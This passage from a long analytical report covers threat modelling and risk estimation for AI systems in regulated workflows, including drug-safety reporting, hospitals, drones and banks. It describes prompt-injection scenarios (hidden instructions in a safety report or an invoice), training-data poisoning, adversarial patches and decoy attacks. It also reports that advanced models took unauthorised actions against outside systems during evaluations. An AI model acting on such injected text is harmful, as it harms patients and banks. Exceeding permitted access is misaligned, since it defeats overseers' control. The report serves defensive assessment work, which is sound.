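| Cassava example (demonstration of a leaf classifier) | 54 → 43 | 0 → 9 |

The eight improvements did not lower the level of any of the most feasible attacks on KServe or vLLM. Those attacks depended on core controls outside the eight, such as access control and request limits. The researchers also made real changes to copies of these two projects, adding an automated component list and a code scanner. In each copy, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0.

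These tests show that the ratings respond to changes in the controls. The accuracy of the ratings remains untested, because nobody attacked the projects to see whether techniques at level 3 succeed more often than techniques at level 0. A red team could check this by trying ten techniques from each end of the scale on the same system.

People also have to assign the scores. A second assessor independently scored KServe and vLLM and agreed with the first on 18 of 30 scores. Only one pair of scores differed by more than one level. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. This seems optimistic, because 7 of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and a higher score, and a single 0 can put a technique at level 3. With the second assessor's scores for KServe (1 for access control and 0 for request limits), the feasibility of model extraction in the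 example above would be 3 instead of 2. If the evidence is still ambiguous after discussion, the researchers keep the lower score.

The choice of substitutes has an even larger effect. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all 54 techniques were at level 3 for all five projects, both before and after the improvements. They recommend treating a policy as too strict if it puts more than about 90% of techniques at the top level for most trial projects.

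Rules can also help earlier, when a team is still looking for threats. Ullah, Haleem and Ullah (2025) use 30 rules in *OntoSecAI* to match the parts of an AI system to known threats, and they tried the method on ten case studies. The rules of Huang and colleagues apply later, to rate how well the system's controls address those threats.

### Feasibility without probability

The framework's main limitation is that it measures how feasible an attack is given the controls, not how probable it is. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has already reached the relevant position and can try as often as they like. They do not model how often anyone tries, what attackers would gain or how they would adapt to the defence. A level 3 rating for prompt injection at the drug company would mean that a core defence was missing or undocumented. The rating would be the same whether a thousand distributors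 or none had tried the attack last year.

This restriction lets an auditor check a rating against documents without guessing what criminals will do. The FDA makes a related separation for medical devices, recommending a security risk assessment alongside the safety one, partly because the factors to assess can differ.

Readers can still mistake the ratings for probabilities, especially when they are added up. Huang and colleagues multiply each technique's feasibility by its impact, which they set at 2 for every technique, and add the products. KServe's total falls from 198 to 184 after the eight improvements. The levels are only ranks, so this 7% drop does not measure how much risk has fallen. Moving from level 1 to level 0 may not prevent as much harm as moving from level 3 to level 2. Huang and colleagues treat the total as a rough summary and put more weight on the number of techniques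 at each level.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

Under product-security standards, assessors rate an attack's feasibility by estimating how much effort it takes, with less effort meaning a higher rating. A software manual from No Magic lists five factors in this rating: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A European standard for evaluating IT products within a fixed time also includes a method for calculating attack potential, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022).

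The table below applies the five factors to two attacks from earlier sections. The entries are rough judgements.

| Factor | Distributor's letter | Radiology technician |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An hour | Several weeks |
| Expertise | Little | Some understanding of how image models learn |
| Knowledge of the target | That a model reads the post | How the hospital selects its training images |
| Window of opportunity | Any day | Before the next retraining |
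| Equipment | A word processor | Access to the image archive |

The letter takes less effort on every factor. An assessor still needs both effort scores and control scores, because there may be a strong filter against an easy attack and no defence against a difficult one.

Effort scores can also become outdated quickly. Finding wording that fools a particular model may take skill and patience, but anyone who receives a copy can use it without either. The assessor should therefore score the effort needed to reuse an attack as well as the effort needed to find it.

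### Five conditions for a plausible scenario

Together, these methods suggest five conditions that a scenario should meet before an assessor calls it structurally plausible. The table applies them to the distributor's letter and to the fake patients who describe heart symptoms to an AI scribe.

| Condition | Distributor's letter | Fake patients |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can reach an entry point | Yes, the company has to read its post | Yes, patients can book appointments |
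| A connected path leads from there to the decision | Yes, if nobody rereads cases marked non-serious | Only if the health system retrains its models on the notes |
| The technique has worked on a comparable system | Partly, since hidden instructions have steered models that give medical advice | No, most experiments used triggers that are rare in clean data |
| The existing controls would not stop it | Unknown until the company tests them | Probably, because the notes accurately record what the recruits said |
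| The attacker gains something | Only if he has to send the letter | Unclear |

The second condition is easy to check from a data-flow diagram. The third requires more judgement, because it depends on what counts as comparable. Experiments on chatbots, for instance, are only partial evidence that the distributor's attack is plausible.

The distributor's scenario is weak on the fifth condition. If he wants to hide a case of liver failure, his simplest option is to throw the report away. The hidden instruction makes sense only if he has to forward the report, perhaps because his contract requires it and the company audits him. An assessor who asked only whether the attack would work could easily miss this.

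FDA would not let a device maker use the fifth condition, motive, to dismiss a weakness. MedCrypt, a medical-device security company, describes manufacturers who asked, "Why would someone actually want to hack this thing?" In a post on an earlier version of the guidance, the company explains that manufacturers cannot use an estimate of probability to justify leaving out a control. An assessor can follow this rule and still use motive to decide which scenarios to study first, as long as they also repair known weaknesses that no attacker has an obvious motive to exploit.

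Zhang recommends specifying assumptions about the attacker's motive and resources before testing begins. The proposal lists six attributes, including technical skill, money and time horizon. It concerns the misuse of models that anyone can download, but the advice applies equally to a hospital. If the assessor writes down that the technician has 300 images and six weeks, nobody can later assume he has 10,000 images to make the scenario seem plausible.

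The philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes possibilities shown to be consistent with what is known from possibilities that nobody has ruled out. The fake-patient scenario belongs to the second group, since nobody has planted a common phrase in clinical notes and shown that a model learns the wrong lesson from it. The distributor's attack would move to the first group if the company ran the test described earlier on 300 closed cases and found that some of the seriousness marks changed.

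A rating of 3 in Huang and colleagues' framework can fall into either group. The Cassava example scored 0 on all 15 controls, so it received the highest feasibility level for all 54 techniques. This shows only that the assessor found no evidence of a defence, not that the attacks would work. An assessment should record whether a control is known to be missing or is just undocumented, because the company may be able to fix a documentation gap by finding the right file.

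### Why detail lowers the probability

Suppose the assessor divides the distributor's attack into five steps: the distributor sends the letter, the hidden text survives scanning, the model acts on it, nobody rereads the case, and no other report about the patient arrives. If each step is 80% likely and the steps are independent, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Many people would guess a higher figure, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine even though it can only make it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Their estimates were higher than those a second group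 gave for a break in relations alone.

The 33% figure assumes that the five steps are independent. If each step is 80% likely but the steps may be related, the probability of the whole scenario can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if the same 80% of companies failed at every step and the rest failed at none. It would be 0 if every company had an effective defence at exactly one step, with a fifth of companies defended at each. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, criticise published estimates of AI risk for often overlooking such dependencies. The assessor can avoid the problem by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, because those estimates can be multiplied even if the steps are related.

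The number of steps can also distort the result. An assessor who divided the same attack into ten steps and rated each at 80% would get an overall probability of 11%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models cyberattacks that use AI, leaves the attacker's initial reconnaissance as a single step because its probability of success is close to 100%.

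A low probability for one scenario does not make the whole workflow safe. If three independent routes lead to the same harm and each has a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A detailed scenario helps the company find places to intervene, but it also has to consider the other routes to estimate the overall risk.

### What a clean record rules out

The upper limit of 3/(*nd*) mentioned earlier is how common attacks could be before it would be surprising to have noticed none. Let *r* be the yearly rate of attacks per workflow, *n* the number of workflow-years observed and *d* the share of attacks that defenders notice. Defenders would then expect to notice *rnd* attacks. If attacks occur independently, the probability of noticing none is e^(−*rnd*). This falls to 5% when *rnd* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *r* is about 3/(*nd*).

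| Share of attacks noticed | Upper limit on the yearly rate for 1,000 workflow-years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |

At an annual rate of 3%, there would be about 30 attacks a year on 1,000 workflows. Defenders who notice one in ten would notice three a year on average, but none in one year out of twenty.

The detection rate is therefore as important as the number of workflows, and companies seldom know it. They can measure it by planting harmless test attacks. Suppose a company inserts 30 altered cases into a copy of its workflow and the staff notice three. The best estimate of *d* is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Even if all 1,000 workflows had the same detection rate, the upper limit on the attack rate could be from about 1% to 14%.

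The formula also treats the workflows as separate observations. If all 1,000 use the same vendor's model, one attacker could compromise them together, and a year without an attack on that vendor is closer to one observation than to 1,000.

If drug companies reported every letter with hidden instructions, including those that a filter stopped, they would learn something about how often people try the attack without waiting for one to succeed. Ortega (2025) points out in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that reporting systems in fields such as aviation and nuclear power include near misses or early warning signs. Ortega's proposal covers only extreme threats from the most advanced AI systems, but drug companies could apply the same principle.

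### Whether attackers would choose these routes

Even a feasible attack on an AI system may be less attractive than an ordinary cyberattack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites Apruzzese and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues for the objection that academic attacks on AI often bear little resemblance to what real attackers do. Most of these academic attacks rely on mathematical optimisation, and many may fail outside the laboratory. An attacker who can break into the surrounding computer system often has an easier way to reach the same goal.

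Known incidents support the objection. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The models exploited a file format that can run an attacker's code when someone loads the model, and did not contain subtly poisoned behaviour. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Some installations fetched it and sent private data to the attackers. None of these attackers needed mathematics, and neither did the man who wore wigs to get past ID.me.

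Past behaviour is a weak guide to attacks on systems that companies have only recently deployed. An attacker could not manipulate a language model by putting instructions in a safety report until language models were used to read those reports. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), for example, ranks 333 ATT&CK techniques largely by how many entities have used them and how hard they are to detect, and then relates them to AI. MITRE explicitly cross-references only 33 of them to ATLAS, so the study infers the other links. The record of past attacks is much less informative about attacks on the models than about attacks on hospital networks.

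ATLAS grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 57 in May 2026. Some of this growth may reflect more active collecting, because MITRE moved to monthly releases and made it easier to submit cases. At least one predicted attack, hidden instructions in papers under review, has since occurred.

The objection is strongest for attacks that require special access or calculation, such as the technician's 300 altered images. It is much weaker for prompt injection, which requires only a sentence in a document and may be easier than breaking into a network. Assessors can use the objection as a test by naming the easiest other way for the same attacker to reach the same goal. If a technician who wanted to harm patients could simply change a diagnosis in the hospital's records, assessors would need to explain why he would choose the slower method of poisoning. He might want to affect patients at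 other hospitals, or to avoid leaving his name on the record.

### The case for and against numbers

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. They argue that scenarios without these estimates cannot support decisions about costs and benefits. In their survey of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, every field combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. They recommend structured methods for questioning experts, checks on the accuracy of the experts' estimates, and explicit statements of uncertainty. Where precise figures are not feasible, they accept categories or rating scales, such as those in the UK's National Risk Register.

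These methods are harder to apply to attacks on regulated workflows. Engineers in nuclear power can count how often a valve fails, but an attacker can choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage. Checking experts' estimates also requires known outcomes. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the distributor's attack at 1% and another at 10%, a few years without a confirmed incident will give little evidence of who is right. A single figure can also hide the assumptions behind it, as the 0–80% range for the five-step scenario shows.

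A company can still use numbers to find the point at which its decision would change. Suppose it would cost $40,000 a year to have people reread the cases the model marks non-serious, and one suppressed safety report would cost $4 million in fines, lawsuits and withdrawn products. The review pays for itself if the yearly probability of a successful attack that it would prevent is above 1%. The company only needs to judge whether the probability exceeds that threshold, so it doesn't have to decide between estimates of 2% and 6%.

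If defenders notice every attack, the clean record of 1,000 workflow-years puts the upper limit on the annual attack rate per workflow at 0.3%, which is low enough to settle this question. If they notice only one in ten, the limit rises to 3%, which is too high to settle it. The company would learn more by planting test cases to measure its detection rate than by asking another expert for a probability.

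## A red-against-blue war game with counted results

A team can't tell from its threat model how many attacks it has missed. It can get some idea by having a second team plan attacks on the same system and comparing the results. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe such a comparison in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. They ran it as a war game at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a base. Although this is not a regulated workflow, the game is useful because the researchers counted how many attacks the defenders had foreseen and how many worked.

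One operator supervises the whole swarm and tells an AI agent what the drones should do. The agent sends mission commands through a server that gives it access to the surveillance and flight functions. Flight control software steers the drones. A computer vision model searches the sensor data and passes on what it detects, and alerts go back to the operator. If the system doesn't report an intruder, the operator sees nothing that calls for a decision, just as the person in charge at the drug company sees nothing that calls for one when the company's model marks a liver failure as non-serious.

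### STPA-Sec in four steps

Both teams used STPA-Sec, the security version of the safety method Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA covers accidents caused by broken components, as well as those in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. It starts with the harm and works back to its causes, whereas STRIDE starts with the parts of the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

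The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the drones, these were death or injury, damage to equipment or property, failure to defend the base, and a leak of sensitive information. The analyst also lists the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two drones flying too close together are a hazard even if they don't collide. The handbook suggests listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to see in a long list.

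The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback returns. It focuses on who can make whom do something, rather than on where text can travel, as the data-flow table for expense claims did. The diagram includes the human operator as one controller among several.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a required command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. One unsafe control action in the game was a drone failing to issue an alert when an unidentified person was present.

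Finally, the analyst works out scenarios that would cause each unsafe action. In ordinary STPA, dirt on a camera might explain a missing alert. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes, such as someone spraying paint on the camera. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one repair may prevent both. This step probably depends most on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal procedure for it, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

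### Attacking without the plans

The blue team knew how the system worked. The red team did not, so it used a modified form of the four steps.

| Step | Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Listed those to prevent | Chose those an attacker would want to cause |
| Control structure | Drew the system | Worked out what any such system would have to do |
| Unsafe control actions | Found them in the diagram | Found them with incomplete knowledge |
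| Attack scenarios | Preferred defences that work against several attacks | Preferred attacks that work on several designs, and listed what it would have to find out first |

Red worked out the control structure using a design method that Walsh and colleagues attribute to Poh. It identified five responsibilities: setting the mission plan, avoiding obstacles and other aircraft, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable and on its route, and recognising what to report. All five existed in blue's system. This was a fairly easy test, because it is hard to imagine a surveillance drone without them, but it shows that an attacker can work out part of a system's control structure without stealing any documents.

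An outside attacker would find this step even easier in a regulated workflow, because anyone can read in the side-effect rule which tasks a drug company has to perform. The attacker would still have to find out which of these tasks a model performs and who checks the model's work.

Both teams listed the same four losses, but in different orders. Blue began with death and injury and ended with the leak of information, while Red put the leak first and the failure to defend the base second. If the order reflects priorities, defenders who divide their time by severity of harm may spend the least on what the attacker wants most. The hazards also largely matched, except that Blue had not listed a drone becoming uncontrollable.

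### Three ways to prevent an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks in detail, all meant to stop a drone from reporting an intruder.

Red first proposed dressing the intruders like the base's own troops, because the drones protecting the base must not raise an alert for those troops. Blue had planned to identify its own people with AprilTags, simple printed square codes that a camera can read, so clothing would make no difference and the attack failed. This result applies only to the disguise red proposed. An intruder could photograph an AprilTag and try to copy it, but the researchers report only one red move and one blue answer for each of the three attacks, so red never gets to try this.

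Red also proposed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make an image model err as much as possible. The vision model might miss intruders wearing such patches, even though any person would notice them. Blue had considered two defences, training the model on examples of such patterns and processing the images to weaken them. The outcome was that someone would have to test the attack in practice, which is better than forcing a verdict because the answer depends on distance, angle, light and the particular model. The test could be small. If people wearing a patch walked past the camera 60 times and the model detected them every time, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5% for that patch under those conditions.

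The third attack used decoys. When a drone picks up something ambiguous, it automatically leaves its planned route to investigate. Red would create ambiguous signals in one place and send the intruders through another. Blue had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

In the decoy attack, the drone does what its designers wanted, but the attacker chooses when and where. No component fails, and nobody deceives the vision model about a person it can see, so an analyst going through a catalogue of attacks on AI models could easily miss it. Sending a second drone to cover the stretch the first one left might not solve this, because red's list also includes an attack that makes two drones investigate at once.

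### Counting the 21 attacks

Red proposed 21 attacks in all, and the researchers classified each one by relevance, by whether blue had anticipated it, and by outcome.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 | 1 |
| Anticipated by the blue team | 10 | 11 |
| At least partly successful | 10 | 11 |

The ten attacks that worked at least in part divide into groups of three and seven. The three probably succeeded fully and the seven partly, because the key to the published list gives the outcomes in that order. The list has only 20 numbered attacks, one fewer than the total. The missing one may be the attack that was not relevant, but Walsh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

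The outcome of the patch attack was undecided, but the successes, partial successes and failures in the table add up to all 21 attacks, so the researchers must have counted it as one of the three. The reported share of attacks that worked at least in part is 48%, but it could be anywhere from 43% to 52%, depending on how they counted the patch attack and what a practical test would show.

Knowing how many of the 11 unforeseen attacks succeeded would be more useful. The totals alone are consistent with any number from zero to ten, although the decoy was presumably one that succeeded. The number matters because a successful attack calls for better controls if blue foresaw it and better threat modelling if it did not.

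Walsh and colleagues also ask whether red or blue won. A count can't answer this, because it gives a drone hitting a thin wire the same weight as a diversion that lets intruders into the base.

### Limits of a single game

This was one game about one system, with no comparison group. The researchers conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks. The blue team anticipated ten, but engineers using STRIDE or an informal whiteboard session might have anticipated as many. To find out, the institute would have to give several blue teams the same drone system, have each use a different method, and test them all against the same attacks.

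The participants decided the outcomes through discussion, not through live tests like those some financial authorities require. There were so few attacks that if the participants misjudged two in the same direction, the true share of at least partial successes would be 38% or 57%.

Both teams used the same method, which could have made the number of misses too low or too high. Two teams that start from similar lists of losses and hazards will probably think of more of the same attacks than strangers would, so a real attacker might surprise the defenders more often. But red could also have included attacks that no real attacker would bother with. This game was not designed to test how well people playing a role predict real opponents, though other experiments have done so.

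The percentages also depend on how finely red divided its ideas. Red listed diverting one drone and diverting two at once as separate attacks, and did the same with two attacks on satellite positioning. Another team might have combined each pair and reported 19 attacks. The percentages are best read as "about half", and only for these two teams.

### What one team overlooks

Even so, the 11 misses suggest that a team making a threat model alone can overlook a lot. Blue knew the system, followed a structured method and had good reason to be thorough, but it still failed to foresee about half of what red thought of. Checking its own work would probably not have helped, because every attack scenario it had written could trace correctly to an unsafe action and a loss even though other scenarios were missing.

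The teams' results diverged late in the analysis. They agreed on all four losses, and blue identified five of red's six hazards, but blue anticipated only 10 of red's 21 attacks. Walsh and colleagues point out that hazards don't depend on how engineers build the system, which helps explain why the teams mostly agreed on them. Attacks do depend on those details, and there are many more possible attacks than hazards. A company with limited time could therefore have one team define the losses and hazards and bring in outsiders for the attack scenarios. That team might miss a hazard, as blue did with uncontrollable drones, but a short review by the outsiders might catch it.

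The overlap between two lists can also indicate how many attacks both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Here, blue's anticipated attacks are the marked fish and red's list is the second catch. Blue had anticipated 10 of red's 21 attacks. Suppose blue had anticipated 30 attacks in total. The estimate for all attacks would then be 30 × 21 ÷ 10, or 63. The two teams together would have found 41 of them, leaving an estimated 22 that neither had thought of.

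This calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that all attacks are equally easy to think of, but neither is true here. Some attacks occur to everybody, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The calculation is still an easy check for a company that already has two lists, and a reason not to treat the combined list as complete.

The main objection to using more teams is the labour involved. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive, and attributes its limited use to that labour rather than to a lack of value. A language model could act as an inexpensive second analyst, but the paper treats such tools as safety-relevant systems themselves and applies STPA to them as a class. A language model might also miss what the first team missed, particularly if that team used a similar one to write its threat model.

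### Attacks on the model and attacks on the system

The war game was partly a response to criticism from within the institute. Walsh and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anusha Sinha and others compared red-teaming of generative AI with red-teaming of ordinary computer systems. Sinha's team found that AI red teams concentrate on the model instead of the system around it and don't connect their attacks to real-world harm. They criticise a "tendency to optimize attack efficiency" without thoroughly considering what the weaknesses would lead to.

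*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers reported no planning stage with the client, no scanning of the system and no attacks on the ordinary software. A company's own red team may do all of this without writing about it, so published papers are an imperfect guide to practice. But the omission matters for anyone who has to judge a regulated workflow from the published research.

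The medical-advice experiment is typical of such research because it tested the models without the doctors and pharmacists around them. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example from research on jailbreaks, which critics say often ignores whether a person could find the forbidden content with a web search. They add that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by surrounding them with the right controls.

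Researchers outside the institute have made the same criticism. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to the narrow search for flaws in individual models. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teams should prioritise system-level safety and realistic threat models. Unclear vocabulary may be part of the problem. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the terms to military war games between red and blue teams and describes the meaning of "red-teaming" as fuzzier in AI than in cybersecurity.

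Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest path, whether it leads through a model or through ordinary code. They therefore reject the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own red teams, bug bounties and centres for disclosing weaknesses, and that cybersecurity practices would hold the field back.

The drone game mostly supports that reply. By a rough count, only five of the 20 listed attacks target an AI model. They include a prompt injection placed in the drone's surroundings and false alarms that corrupt the agent's memory. The others use thin wires, mirrors that confuse the distance sensor, radio jamming, drained batteries or so many alerts that the operator can't keep up. Walsh and colleagues credit STPA-Sec with widening the view beyond the model. The choice of system must have helped too, because a drone has many physical targets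 that a program reading letters does not. The game also showed why the model needs testing, since discussion alone couldn't settle whether the patch would work.

### The four steps applied to a safety report

One example is the drug company's decision on whether a reported side effect is serious. The losses are harm to patients who keep taking a drug whose danger nobody has noticed, and withdrawal of the drug's approval. The hazard is a serious, unlisted case that has not reached the FDA after 15 days. In the control structure, the safety physician sets the model's rules, the model selects cases for the urgent queue, and the physician checks a sample of its decisions to see whether it is working properly. The model acts unsafely if it keeps a serious case out of the urgent queue or puts it there too late. The distributor's hidden sentence could cause the first error. An attacker could also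 copy the decoy attack by sending many ambiguous letters that contain no instructions. The model would correctly refer every letter to the physician, and genuine urgent cases would wait while she read them.

STPA-Sec is less well suited to paperwork than to drones. *Data Flow Based Extension of the System Theoretic Process Analysis* reports limitations of the method, especially for systems built around flows of data, and develops an extension for them. A control diagram of the drug company would show that the physician controls the model, but not necessarily that the distributor's sentence can reach another model at a partner company through the case narrative. The analyst would also need a data-flow table like the one for expense claims to find that path.

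## Financial regulation: tabletop exercises and live attack tests

In finance, public authorities organise exercises, and EU law requires some banks to let hired attackers try to break into their live systems. The table compares the AI exercises that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran in 2024, the live tests that European and British authorities oversee, and the exercises that the G7 countries announced in October 2026.

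| | CISA's AI exercises | Live tests (DORA, TIBER-EU, CBEST) | G7 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Officials, AI companies and, in the second exercise, operators of critical infrastructure | Hired attackers against defenders who don't know about the test | Finance ministries and central banks, perhaps with private firms |
| What the attacker targets | An AI system, in a script | The bank's live systems | The financial system, in a script |
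| Who judges | The participants, through discussion | Events decide, and the authority checks that the test followed the rules | Not announced |
| What comes out | A public playbook | Confidential reports and a repair plan | Revised crisis manuals |

Only the live tests have a real opponent, as the drone game did.

### Attacks made with AI and attacks on a bank's AI

Officials and journalists use "AI cyberattack" for two different problems. In one, attackers use AI against ordinary computer systems. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker got into devices with stolen passwords because the owners had set weak ones and required no second login check. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) describes attacks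 on South Korean banks, reportedly carried out with advanced AI tools, that exposed data on at least 140,000 people.

In the other, the attacker targets an AI system that the bank itself uses. Suppose a bank's language model reads the invoices that business customers attach to large payments and decides which payments a fraud analyst should see. A fraudster hides a sentence in an invoice stating that an analyst has already cleared the payment. Stronger passwords and faster software updates would have stopped much of what GAO describes, but they would not stop this attack, because the fraudster is a customer with a valid login and the model isn't missing an update.

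A criminal can combine attacks made with AI and attacks on AI by having one model write hundreds of invoices to fool another. An exercise about one kind of attack still leaves a bank largely unprepared for the other, and most official concern in 2026 has been about attacks made with AI. Colliander cites an International Monetary Fund finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely had time to fix a weakness before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from the year before.

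Sometimes there is no human attacker. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A bank targeted in this way would defend itself much as it would against a criminal with the same tools. But it would also want to telephone the company running the model, which might be able to stop it at once. An exercise is a good way to check whether the bank's staff have the company's number.

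The financial industry's own exercises have used AI differently, as a tool for the attacker. FS-ISAC (2024), an association through which financial firms share information about threats, invited its members to a half-day tabletop exercise in October 2024. The fictional attacker used deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine public confidence in the financial sector, which could lead to bank runs. A bank that used no AI could still be a victim of such an attack.

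### CISA's two exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran exercises on attacks against AI through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The first took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, it lasted four hours and more than 50 experts attended. Participating companies included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI.

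The second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, simulated an AI security incident in financial services. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models, counted more than 90 experts at the event, some of them from the financial sector.

Little about that incident is public. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported after the first exercise that CISA had not disclosed the simulated attack, and that this was standard for tabletop exercises. CISA later published the first scenario, but in September 2025 its web page for both exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, included only that one. The page therefore doesn't show whether the attacker in the financial scenario poisoned a fraud model, hid instructions in a document or stole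 a chatbot's data.

CISA's public objectives were to explore how companies and governments could share information about an incident involving AI, to examine how companies respond to one that unfolds in several stages, and to find gaps in their plans. None of the objectives was to find out whether an attack would work, and the format wouldn't have allowed it. If 50 people speak in turn for four hours, each has less than five minutes. They can say whom they would call, but they don't have time to work out why a model misread an invoice.

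Participants disagreed about whether an attack on AI needs special preparation. Some told Axios that it would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Lucas, who took part in one of the exercises and wrote about it in *Thoughts*, instead sees AI as a technique that fields such as finance and health care will absorb, and expects their existing procedures to be robust enough to adapt.

Lucas is probably right about a bank's contacts, since the bank already knows how to report a fraud and whom to call when a supplier fails, but probably wrong about diagnosis. A bank hit by ransomware knows at once that it has been attacked, whereas a bank whose model has cleared a few bad payments may have suffered an attack or an ordinary error. To tell which, it may need records that only the model's supplier holds. It may also need to know what happened at other banks. If ten banks using the same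 model each wrongly clear three payments to the same recipient, each bank's three look like bad luck. The total of thirty does not, but only someone who receives reports from all ten banks can see it.

### The playbook and its aftermath

The playbook that resulted from the exercises, published in January 2025, is meant to make such reports possible. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems and how CISA may use that information, and it includes checklists of what to report. According to CISA, about 150 specialists helped shape it through the two exercises. The second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. A tabletop exercise suits this purpose because people who try to follow a procedure soon notice missing steps. However, there is no public account of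 the discussion, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the playbook changed as a result.

Lucas's main criticism also applies to the playbook. He calls "information sharing" too broad a problem and suspects companies already have enough channels but see more risk than benefit in using them. Members of a collaborative group may be one another's customers, competitors and suppliers. A bank that reported a failure of its fraud model to such a group could alert its rivals and annoy the supplier it depends on. A checklist makes the report easier to write but doesn't give the bank a stronger reason to send it. Lucas suggests starting from what each party lacks and setting more detailed rules about who receives what and which details the sender removes first.

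CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but its later work on the subject has taken other forms. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, the web page still listed only two exercises and described the playbook as something CISA was going to write. The agency published a new strategic plan in October 2026 while "still recovering from major workforce cuts" (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). In the same month CISA, the standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

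CISA's place in government is less certain. By November 2026 the White House had set up an AI task force on cybersecurity risks, and public discussions of the task force had left CISA out. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency. A procedure from early 2025 needs another exercise to check whether the people on its contact list still hold their jobs.

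### Live attacks under DORA, TIBER-EU and CBEST

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo live attack tests, known as threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, hired attackers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target that firm. The Bank of England introduced the approach in 2014 as CBEST. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework, TIBER-EU, and revised it in 2025 to fit DORA. The frameworks differ in detail but follow a similar sequence of steps.

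The bank first sets the scope by listing its critical functions, such as payments, and the systems that support them, including those that suppliers run. The authority approves the list. The invoice-reading model would belong on it because payments depend on the model's output, but a bank that regards the model as a convenience for the fraud department could easily leave it out.

An outside firm then writes a threat-intelligence report on the bank, covering which groups have a reason to attack, what methods they use and what they could learn from public sources, such as employees' names or leaked passwords. The firm also proposes scenarios, and a small control team at the bank chooses at least three under the EU rules. Hardly anyone else at the bank knows that a test is coming.

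The red team attacks the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that the test can move on to later steps. The defenders respond as they would to any intruder, and may detect the attack on the first day or not at all.

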